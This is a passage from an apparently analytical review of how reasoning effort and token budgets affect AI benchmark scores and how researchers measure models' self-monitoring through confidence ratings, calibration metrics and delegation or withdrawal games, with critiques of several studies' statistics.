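| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | $0.31 | $0.46 |
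| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | $0.24 | $0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | $0.05 | $0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 | $0.39 |

High effort cost between 1.5 and 3 times as much without a clear gain. FutureSearch suggests that models at high effort second-guess good findings and chase marginal sources. This may be true, but the drops in score are small and FutureSearch gives no margins of error. If each of the 150 tasks were marked right or wrong, a score near 50% would have a margin of about plus or minus 8 points. Comparing the same tasks at two settings narrows the margin, but probably not enough to make a 2-point difference meaningful.

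Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, looked for a way to put a price on such gains. Their Token Economy Score compares a reasoning model with a baseline that doesn't reason:

score = gain in accuracy, in percentage points / (tokens with reasoning / tokens without)

A 5-point gain in accuracy for five times the tokens scores 1, which is treated as breaking even. The threshold is a convention, since a point of accuracy is worth much more in some jobs than in others.

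Among the models with several settings, the score fell at every increase in effort. This is nearly unavoidable, because a model that doubles its tokens would have to double its gain over the baseline to keep its score, and accuracy can't go above 100%. The changes in accuracy between settings are easier to interpret. The token multipliers below are derived from the reported scores.

| Model | Benchmark | Change of setting | Tokens | Accuracy, points |
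|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond | high to xhigh | × 1.7 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | high to xhigh | × 1.7 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro | medium to xhigh | × 5.9 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 | medium to xhigh | × 2.3 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench | medium to xhigh | × 3.3 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | high to max | × 2.7 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | high to max | × 1.6 | +2.4 |

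Two of the seven changes are negative, and Wani and colleagues attribute them to overthinking. However, the 1.7-point drop on GPQA is only three or four questions, and the researchers had only the average for each benchmark.

They also argue that reasoning helps most where each step builds on the last, as in maths and programming, and least where a task mainly requires knowledge, because a model usually can't deduce a fact it doesn't know. The argument is plausible, but it fits GPQA poorly. They class GPQA as recall, yet in the October audit Inkling's accuracy on it rose from 65.3% at low effort to 87.9% at maximum.

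### Larger budgets and harder tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came to a much more favourable view of extra computation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) kept the effort setting high and raised the limit on the total number of tokens a model could use. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers per task. In half the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other half they told it only that its answer had been saved.

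The gains depended heavily on the benchmark. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, though the test used only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. The gain was only 0.3 points on both SWE-Bench Pro, where the budget rose from 16 million to 30 million tokens, and the medical benchmark HealthBench, where it rose to more than 600 times the usual amount.

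AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in one cybersecurity collection only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On a simulated attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also plotted the fewest tokens that any agent needed for each task against the time the task takes a skilled person. On logarithmic scales the slope was roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes people twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Because each point comes from whichever agent used the fewest tokens, the slope describes what the tasks require rather than how any one model divides its effort. The counts also include tokens the agents reread from their history, so part of the increase on longer tasks comes from rereading rather than reasoning.

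### Why both results can be true

A larger budget affects only runs that would otherwise hit the limit, so it helps with long tasks and makes no difference on easy ones. A higher effort setting makes the model work more on nearly every task, including those it would have solved anyway. On a benchmark with few tasks that the model can solve only with more effort, most of that extra work doesn't change the results.

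The results also depend on how answers are scored. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one, so their curves can't fall even when longer work makes the final answer worse. When they scored only the first or last answer, scores were lower on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then abandoned it. Scores didn't drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents can use software tests to check whether their repairs work.

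Whether extra attempts pay off depends largely on whether something can pick out the right one. If a model has a 10% chance per attempt and makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If the model can check its answers perfectly, the user benefits from all ten attempts. If it picks one of its answers at random, the user's chance of getting a correct one is still 10%. Real attempts aren't independent, but the results show a similar pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it didn't.

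The effect of spending more can vary a lot between tasks within computer security. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges, rose with spending. On BOTS, which tests how well models investigate attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than several rivals. A hacking challenge ends with a secret code that proves success, but an investigator can keep reading records without learning whether the conclusion is right.

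When a task has no built-in check, models can't yet judge their own answers very well. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on varied agent tasks. Longer runs stopped helping after a point. When a model made several separate attempts, often at least one was right, but the model failed to choose it.

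## Confidence ratings as a measure of self-monitoring

Researchers usually test how well a model judges its own answers by getting a confidence score for each answer and comparing the scores with whether the answers were correct.

### Where the scores come from

The simplest method is to ask the model to answer a question and then rate the chance that its answer is right, for instance from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but models tend to use few of the available numbers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings from three small reasoning models on maths problems. Fewer than 5% of the ratings were below 50%, and most were at a few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

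Researchers can also measure confidence using the probabilities the model computes for each token. On a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all the answer letters. On an open question, it can be the average log probability of the tokens in the answer. These scores are fine-grained, but many commercial providers don't release the probabilities. The scores also partly measure how predictable the wording is, since a model can give an answer a high probability overall but split that probability among several phrasings.

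A third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Seven identical answers out of ten give a score of 70%. This multiplies the compute needed, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared these methods on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. It also scored phrases such as "probably" by how confident they sounded to native speakers. Token probabilities were the best calibrated and stated numbers the worst. This order may not hold everywhere, because *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities, at least for models trained on human feedback.

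### Calibration error and AUROC

To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence, such as 80 to 90%, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total.

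Sensitivity needs a different measure, usually the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Here are three invented models that each get 80 out of 100 questions right. The last column is the Brier score, explained below.

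| Model | Confidence ratings | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Informative | 90% on 80 answers (72 right), 40% on 20 answers (8 right) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Overconfident | 100% on the 80 right answers, 99% on the 20 wrong ones | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The constant model is perfectly calibrated because it is right 80% of the time when it gives 80%. But its 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones form 1,600 pairs, all of them ties, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its ratings can't help a user find the 20 mistakes. The overconfident model is badly calibrated, but a user with a few graded answers would soon learn to read 99% as a sign that the answer may be wrong. The constant model's ratings can't be reinterpreted this way because they are the same for every answer.

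Training can improve calibration without improving sensitivity. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with the reward

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

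The squared term in that reward, averaged over all answers, is the Brier score, and lower is better. It reflects calibration and sensitivity, but it also depends on accuracy, which makes it hard to interpret. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-choice questions. Some were about things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both with 0.103. However, a model that was right 90% of the time and always stated 100% confidence would score 0.10 without any self-monitoring.

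ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, isn't the best calibrated. With the top two scores equal to three decimal places, this is thin evidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* has a clearer case. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model of 32 billion parameters on the same 300 questions. Gemini was more accurate, but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125).

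### Why accuracy matters

A model's self-assessment can look accurate just because the model is usually right. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, gave three commercial models trivia questions and asked them, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's "yes" or "no" matched its result 90.7% of the time. But it got 92.7% of the questions right, so it would have matched more often by always answering "yes". This was also true of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

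AUROC avoids this problem, since a constant "yes" scores 0.5. But it still tends to be higher on easier tasks, as Fleming and Lau (2014) explain for people in *How to measure metacognition*. Someone who can only guess at yes-or-no questions will get about half of them right by luck, and has no way to rate the lucky answers higher than the wrong ones. A low AUROC can therefore result from poor self-monitoring or just from a hard task.

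Signal detection theory can separate the two. In a task from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), the model sees a sentence and must decide whether the experimenters deleted the word "the" from it. The theory assumes that a single number can represent how much evidence each sentence provides for a deletion. Sentences with a deletion provide more evidence on average, but the amounts for each kind of sentence follow a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The model answers "deleted" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

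The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). Nobody can observe the evidence directly, but the answers reveal the distance:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of deletions that the model catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of intact sentences that it wrongly flags. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With 84% hits and 16% false alarms, the z values are about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2. If the model lowers its criterion and answers "deleted" more readily, it might have 98% hits and 50% false alarms. Its accuracy then drops from 84% to 74%, but the z values are about 2 and 0, so d′ is still about 2, because the model can tell deletions from intact sentences as well as before.

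An ideal rater would use the same evidence to set confidence, giving higher ratings the further the evidence is from the criterion. Evidence close to the criterion could easily have come from either kind of sentence, while evidence far from it rarely leads to a wrong answer. Given d′ and the criterion, the theory predicts how well these ratings would separate right answers from wrong ones.

Meta-d′ reverses this calculation by finding the d′ that an ideal rater would need to produce the model's actual ratings. Because the two measures have the same units, researchers can divide meta-d′ by d′. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the evidence behind the answers, and a ratio of 0.7 means that they use 70% of it.

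This comparison uses two invented models. Their accuracies and AUROCs are calculated from the theory, assuming that the models favour neither answer and rate their confidence on a fine scale.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 69% |
| meta-d′ | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| AUROC of its ratings | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| AUROC of ideal ratings | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| meta-d′ / d′ | 0.6 | 0.9 |

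A user would probably prefer the stronger model because it makes fewer mistakes, and they are slightly easier to identify from its confidence ratings. But those ratings reflect only 60% of the available evidence, compared with 90% for the weaker model, so someone trying to improve self-monitoring has much more to gain from working on the stronger model.

The meta-d′ method fits tasks with two possible answers and roughly constant difficulty. It doesn't fit open questions, because they don't divide into the two kinds of item needed to calculate hits and false alarms. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that if researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds anyway, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio stays close to 1 however well or badly the model monitors itself.

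Park and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the d′ formula directly to the "yes" and "no" judgments, counting a "yes" on a right answer as a hit and a "yes" on a wrong one as a false alarm. Gemini 3 Flash scored lowest, at 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it had the highest raw agreement. This measure works for open questions, but Fleming and Lau consider it problematic because it assumes that confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width.

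Even on suitable tasks, the correction for accuracy is imperfect. Rahnev (2025) examined 17 measures in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* and found that many depend strongly on task performance.

### Two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5 at medium effort, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp without reasoning and Mistral-Medium-2508. Besides the missing-word task, the models classified texts as positive or negative and sentences as coming from speech or writing. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after every answer. The sentiment task had 20,000 items, and the other two had 10,000 each.

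| Task | Model | d′ | AUROC | meta-d′ / d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
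| Missing word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Missing word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Every ratio is clearly below 1, so all three models lost some of the evidence they had. The correction matters because AUROC also depends on how hard the task is. DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.80 on the sentiment task to 0.57 on the missing-word task, but its ratio barely changed. It found the missing-word task much harder, so its ratings had less evidence to draw on. The two measures can also rank results differently. Mistral has a higher ratio on the speech-or-writing task than DeepSeek has on the sentiment task, but a lower AUROC.

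A decent ratio doesn't guarantee useful ratings, though. On the missing-word task, Mistral's ratio was 0.69 while its AUROC was only 0.55, little better than chance. Its meta-d′ there was 0.86, and ideal ratings on a fine scale would turn that into an AUROC of about 0.64. Ties probably explain much of the gap, since Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings. Meta-d′ estimates the evidence behind the ratings, but a user sees only the ratings. (*Rescaling confidence* examines how the choice of scale affects such results.)

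The items within each task also varied in difficulty, although the method assumes they don't. Some of what looks like self-monitoring may therefore be the ability to recognise a difficult sentence.

In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean warned the models that one of the two answers was risky. In every task, GPT-5 became more reluctant to give that answer. On the speech-or-writing task, for example, its criterion moved from −0.13 without a warning to −1.21 or 1.00, depending on which answer was risky. The other two models' criteria usually shifted in the right direction too, but by less. In most comparisons d′ did not change significantly. It should have fallen if a model had avoided the risky answer at random, so the models seem to have used a simple form of control, avoiding the risky answer mainly where the evidence was weak.

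### Open questions

For open questions, Cacioli used a measure from information theory:

metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before the confidence score is known, and I(correct; confidence) is how much the score reduces that uncertainty. Dividing the second by the first gives 0 if the score is uninformative and 1 if it fully determines whether the answer is right.

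Cacioli tested four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 5,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven levels of randomness, for 224,000 answers in all. The confidence score was the average log probability of the answer's tokens.

To test how useful the scores were in practice, Cacioli kept only the most confident half of the answers and measured how much accuracy improved. A system would gain this much accuracy by abstaining on the other half. The table gives the TriviaQA results for the three models with published gains. The last column shows the largest gain that perfect scores could produce, calculated from the accuracy.

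| Model | Accuracy | Metacognitive information | Gain, points | Largest possible gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 26.3 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 24.4 | 41.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 17.4 | 37.3 |

Mistral-7B came third in both metacognitive information and gain, and all four models had the same rank on both measures, a rank correlation of 1.00. With only four models, this would happen by chance one time in 24. Cacioli argues that differences in accuracy matter less here because each gain is measured within one model. But less accurate models also have more room to improve. Llama-3-8B-Instruct achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and the base model 55%, which reverses their order by raw gain. AUROC gave the same ranking as metacognitive information, so the new measure did not change the ranking.

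Gemma's low score is better supported. Its confidence ratings were the least informative of the four models' on TriviaQA, and it gained the least from abstention even after accounting for its smaller room to improve. All four models' ratings were least informative on TriviaQA's science and technology questions.

Earlier versions of the paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was. This result came largely from a grading error. The automatic grader often rejected right answers that were part of a longer sentence, and it rejected 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the grading, Mistral fell from first place to third. The rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information went from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was zero on Natural Questions. Of the answers the corrected grader still rejects,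 18.4% are right, so small differences between the models remain doubtful.

### Asking about effort and ability instead

Confidence may not be the best rating to ask for. People evaluating themselves also consider how hard they had to work and how capable they feel, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models rate seven things from 1 to 10 after each answer: confidence, effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and whether the task helped with the model's goals. The models included GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several with downloadable weights, and the 38 tasks ranged from proverbs and chess to very difficult science questions.

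Effort and ability were often better than confidence at predicting which answers were right. Effort counts in reverse, so a low rating predicts success. Pleasantness, self-esteem and goals added little. The best rating depended on the kind of task, as these average AUROCs show:

| Kind of task | Confidence | Effort | Best rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural knowledge | 0.681 | 0.769 | effort |
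| Slow, deliberate reasoning | 0.638 | 0.722 | effort |
| Deduction | 0.665 | 0.723 | effort |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.592 | 0.624 | effort |
| Factual knowledge | 0.825 | 0.683 | ability, 0.856 |
| Fast, intuitive judgment | 0.697 | 0.665 | ability, 0.718 |
| Causal reasoning | 0.587 | 0.540 | understanding, 0.600 |
| Average of all 17 kinds | 0.664 | 0.682 | 0.710 |

Effort ratings did better on most reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability ratings did better on tasks that mainly required recalling a fact. This makes sense, since a model can retrieve a wrong fact as easily as a right one. But replacing confidence with effort on every task would gain only about 0.02 on average. Using the best rating for each kind of task raises the gain to about 0.05, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the ratings after seeing the results. The kinds of task also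 overlap, and "factual knowledge" covers only four tasks, two of them about the periodic table.

Not every model benefits much from using other ratings instead of confidence. For GPT-5.2 mini, picking the best rating for each kind of task improved AUROC by less than 0.01 over confidence. When the researchers grouped the tasks by subject instead, confidence was most often the best rating for both GPT-5.2 mini and Claude.

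Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that effort ratings are better calibrated than confidence ratings. This is harder to accept, because an effort rating isn't a probability. They rescaled the effort ratings to run from 0 to 1 and reversed them, but there is no particular reason why an effort of 3 out of 10 should mean a 78% chance of being right.

A larger problem is that the comparison pools answers from different tasks, so a model can score well just by giving higher ratings on easy tasks than on hard ones. On average, the models got 93% of the questions right in one periodic table task and 24% in a chess task. Suppose a model gave every periodic table answer a high rating and every chess answer a low one. With 100 questions of each, its AUROC would be 0.86. Such ratings could help a user decide which tasks to give the model, but they wouldn't help the user find its mistakes within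 a task.

The effort ratings correlated only weakly with the length of the response, and more strongly with the length of the prompt, so they aren't a record of the work done, either. They still helped predict correctness in all 12 models after the researchers controlled for both lengths. As a tougher test, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge how difficult each question would be for a typical college graduate. On the hard tasks, effort ratings added significant information beyond these judgments in only 6 of the 12 models, while ability ratings still did in most.

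## Withdrawing, betting and delegating as measures of self-monitoring

A confidence rating has no consequences for the model, and it may only be a guess at a sensible rating. Language models learn from people's writing, which includes many remarks about what is well known and what is obscure. A model could rate itself 40% confident on a question about a minor football club because a person probably would, without using any information about its own answer. Some researchers therefore look at whether the model withdraws its answer, bets on it or hands the question to somebody else.

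### Dolphins and people

Psychologists developed this approach for animals, which can't put a number on their confidence. Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* describes the first such experiment, published in 1995. A bottlenose dolphin had to press one paddle after a tone of 2,100 Hz and another after any lower tone. Pressing a third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin seldom used the third paddle after very low tones, but used it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz, where it also made the most mistakes.

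The dolphin may have sensed its own uncertainty, or it may have learned to avoid a range of tones that often went unrewarded. Hampton calls information like the tone public, because an observer could use it just as well to predict the dolphin's mistakes. Another possible explanation is response competition, in which an animal with no strong urge to press either main paddle may end up at the third by default. Researchers can rule this out by offering the choice before or after the test instead of during it. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports that apes and macaques pass such tests too.

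Both problems also apply to language models. The apparent difficulty of a question is public information, and when a model must write either an answer or "delegate", the two responses compete.

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, studied people who could volunteer or withhold each answer. In their earlier experiments, some participants lost all their winnings if they volunteered a single wrong answer. A quarter of those participants made no mistakes, but the group gave fewer right answers than people who faced a milder penalty. How much someone withholds therefore depends on the penalty for a mistake as well as on self-monitoring.

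### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, turned these ideas into two games for language models. The Delegate Game works like this:

1. The model answers all the questions in an ordinary test, which provides a baseline.
2. The prompt shows it 50 other questions of the same kind, with its own answers unmarked, and tells it which ones a teammate got right. The teammate is simulated.
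3. For each new question, the model either answers or delegates to the teammate. The goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team.

A model that can judge its own answers should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on 447 science questions from GPQA and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA. Each set had a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

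To separate self-monitoring from public cues, the analysis controlled for each question's subject, human-rated difficulty, answer type, length, and share of non-letter characters. For models with available token probabilities, it also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The measure of self-monitoring was the remaining correlation between delegating a question and having answered it incorrectly in the baseline test.

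Many models had a significant positive correlation, and newer ones generally did better, but the highest value for any model on any question set was 0.3. Few models had a significant correlation on all four sets. Delegation correlated more strongly with the models' uncertainty. On the multiple-choice questions, where uncertainty means how widely the model spread its probability over the options in the baseline test, the correlation reached nearly 0.5. The models may therefore base their decisions on a confidence signal that only moderately predicts correctness.

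These correlations are hard to read as scores out of 1. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions wrong on its own and delegates only 10 of those 50. Its correlation, before any adjustment for cues, is only 0.33, because it also answers 40 questions it should have delegated. This matters because some models hardly delegated, even to a teammate who was always right. OpenAI's models were nearly all biased towards answering. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same project, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much. The general pattern was the same when there was no teammate and models could simply pass, so misjudging the teammate probably doesn't explain it.

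The models also relied on public cues, including misleading ones. Several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than average on them. According to the project's first report, *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept delegating questions whose answer was a person, although its accuracy on them was about average.

The delegation game seems to measure self-monitoring better than asking models to rate their confidence. Ackerman did both, and in most comparisons the ratings followed public cues more closely than the delegation decisions did, and followed the models' uncertainty less closely. The models' explanations were even less trustworthy. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices without being asked, and claimed 22% correct answers in one response and 64% in another, although the prompt had not told it how many it got right.

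Response competition could also produce these results, because the model is more likely to choose the token that means "delegate" when its preference among the answers is weak. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first decided only whether to answer, and saw the question again if it decided to answer. The correlations with uncertainty shrank but generally remained positive.

In practice, the models gained little from delegating. A team with good delegation should beat both of its members working alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to achieve this, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team did clearly worse than its better member alone.

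### The Second Chance Game

In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question from the baseline test again and is told, truthfully or not, that its earlier answer was wrong and that it should give a different one. It can't see the earlier answer, so to comply it has to work out what it would have answered and choose something else.

Models often change their answers just because the prompt has changed. Ackerman measured this with a neutral prompt, which says that the earlier response was lost in transmission, and calculated

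lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 50% in the game, its lift is 0.30 / 0.80, or about 0.38, where 1 is a perfect score. Many models had a positive lift, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

A model could also get a positive lift by guessing, picking an implausible option or answering more erratically. Guessing doesn't fit the results, because models with a positive lift did better than chance on questions they had actually got wrong. Picking implausible options doesn't fit either, at least for the four models in *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* with published token probabilities. When these models changed an answer, they chose their original second choice 44 to 73% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. But several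 models did spread their probability more widely in the game, as expected if they were answering more erratically. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets.

Even for these three, the ability may be quite simple. Models changed their answers most often where they had been uncertain, but someone who could foresee their own answers would find the uncertain ones hardest to avoid. A slight push away from the strongest option would produce the models' pattern, because it changes the answer only when another option is close behind.

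The game is also less relevant to self-monitoring than the Delegate Game, because a model could predict what it would answer without being able to predict whether that answer is right.

### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of tasks. The battery has 524 items in six tasks, and 20 models answered each item once. Five of the tasks cover learning, judging claims, social reasoning, attention and comparing magnitudes. In one magnitude item, the model has to pick the larger of 0.000999 and 0.00100. After each answer, the model chooses whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it is right.

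The model makes these choices after it answers, so it doesn't have to choose between them and answering. But the choices have no real stakes. Cacioli analysed them separately from the task scores, and the sample prompts include no penalty for keeping a wrong answer or prize for a successful bet.

The main measure is the withdraw delta:

withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

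Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. It withdraws 8 of its 80 right answers (10%) and 10 of its 20 wrong ones (50%), so its withdraw delta is 40 percentage points. This leaves 72 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Accuracy on the remaining answers rises from 80% to about 88%, but the user loses 8 right answers. A model that withdraws the same share of its right and wrong answers has a delta of zero.

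Cacioli describes three profiles:

- **Blanket confidence:** the model keeps at least 95% of its answers, right or wrong. Four Gemini models and the reasoning version of Qwen 80B did this throughout.
- **Blanket withdrawal:** the model keeps at most 10%. Only DeepSeek-R1 fits.
- **Selective sensitivity:** the withdraw delta is at least 15 points. Eight models reached this on average.

The remaining six models fell between these categories on average. The table lists some of the models in order of accuracy. Both rankings exclude R1.

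| Model | Accuracy rank | Delta rank | Average withdraw delta, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | 9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 19 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 2 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 17 | 5.1 |

Cacioli reports a correlation of +0.16 between accuracy and withdraw delta, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the ranks for accuracy and self-monitoring are largely inverted. Inverted ranks would produce a strong negative correlation, and even among the 12 models in the published ranking, the rank correlation is only about −0.2. Some pairs of models do fit the conclusion, such as Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper also cites the inverted ranks in Cacioli's study of four small models, but those came largely from the grading error described in the previous section.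 The battery's results give good reason not to infer a model's self-monitoring from its accuracy, but no good reason to expect more accurate models to be worse at self-monitoring.

R1's results are the strangest. It withdrew 91 to 99% of its answers in the five tasks, yet its reported accuracy was 100% in four of them. Cacioli suggests that writing out its reasoning raises enough doubt for R1 to withdraw on principle. Reasoning can't have this effect in general, since Qwen 80B Think kept nearly all its answers. Surprisingly, R1 also matched or beat every newer model in the published table on those four tasks. It seems worth checking for a fault in the scoring, or in how R1 interpreted the instructions, before basing a theory on these results.

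### How few mistakes the deltas depend on

The withdraw delta is undefined for a model with no wrong answers and unreliable for one with very few. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a delta of 93 points on comparing magnitudes and 8 on learning. It got 97.7% of the 88 magnitude items right, so it made two mistakes. The 93 points are consistent with Sonnet withdrawing both wrong answers and 6 of its 86 right ones. If it had kept one of the two wrong answers, its delta on that task would have been 43 points, its average over the five tasks would have dropped from 39.4 to 29.4, and it would have ranked fourth instead of first.

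GLM-5's delta of 59 points on social reasoning also depends on just five mistakes. Each model had only one run, so nobody knows how much these numbers would change in a second. The shares of answers kept are more reliable because they use every item.

The profiles also depend on the cut-offs. Moving them by five points changes the classification of 9 or 10 of the 20 models, and GLM-5 misses the cut-off for selective sensitivity by 0.4 points. Applying any set of cut-offs twice gives the same classifications, so the fact that all 20 models keep theirs at the chosen values does not support Cacioli's description of those values as a stability plateau.

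The same caution applies to the finding that the effect of model size varies by family. When the task was judging claims, the delta rose with size from 17.1 to 27.7 points among the three GPT-5.4 models and fell from 30.1 to 11.2 among three Qwen models. But the largest Qwen model is a specialised coding model, so the Qwen models differ in more than size. That model also ranked third on average delta across all five tasks.

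In the learning task, 17 of the 20 models got all six trick items wrong, kept every answer and bet on every one. This result doesn't depend on cut-offs. Six items are too few to measure a rate, but they show that models can share errors that withdrawing doesn't reveal.

### Asking for help before answering

In the battery's sixth task, which has 72 items, the model chooses how to respond before answering, and the choice does affect its score. It can answer directly for full credit if it is right, ask for a hint and get half credit, or decline to answer and get a quarter. If judging an answer afterwards and deciding beforehand whether to get help were the same ability, models that are good at one should be good at the other.

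Cacioli compared each model's withdraw delta with how often it answered directly. The correlation was 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.57, so the data fit anything from a modest negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one. Cacioli acknowledges this and relies more on individual models. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had high deltas but answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli describes as monitoring without regulating.

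That seems too harsh, because answering directly was usually the right choice. Asking for a hint earns at most half a point, so a model should answer directly whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Sonnet scored 0.910 by answering nearly everything directly, and help could have raised its score only on the few questions it was going to miss. Haiku 4.5, which the paper praises for doing both, asked for a hint on 13.9% of items and scored 0.803.

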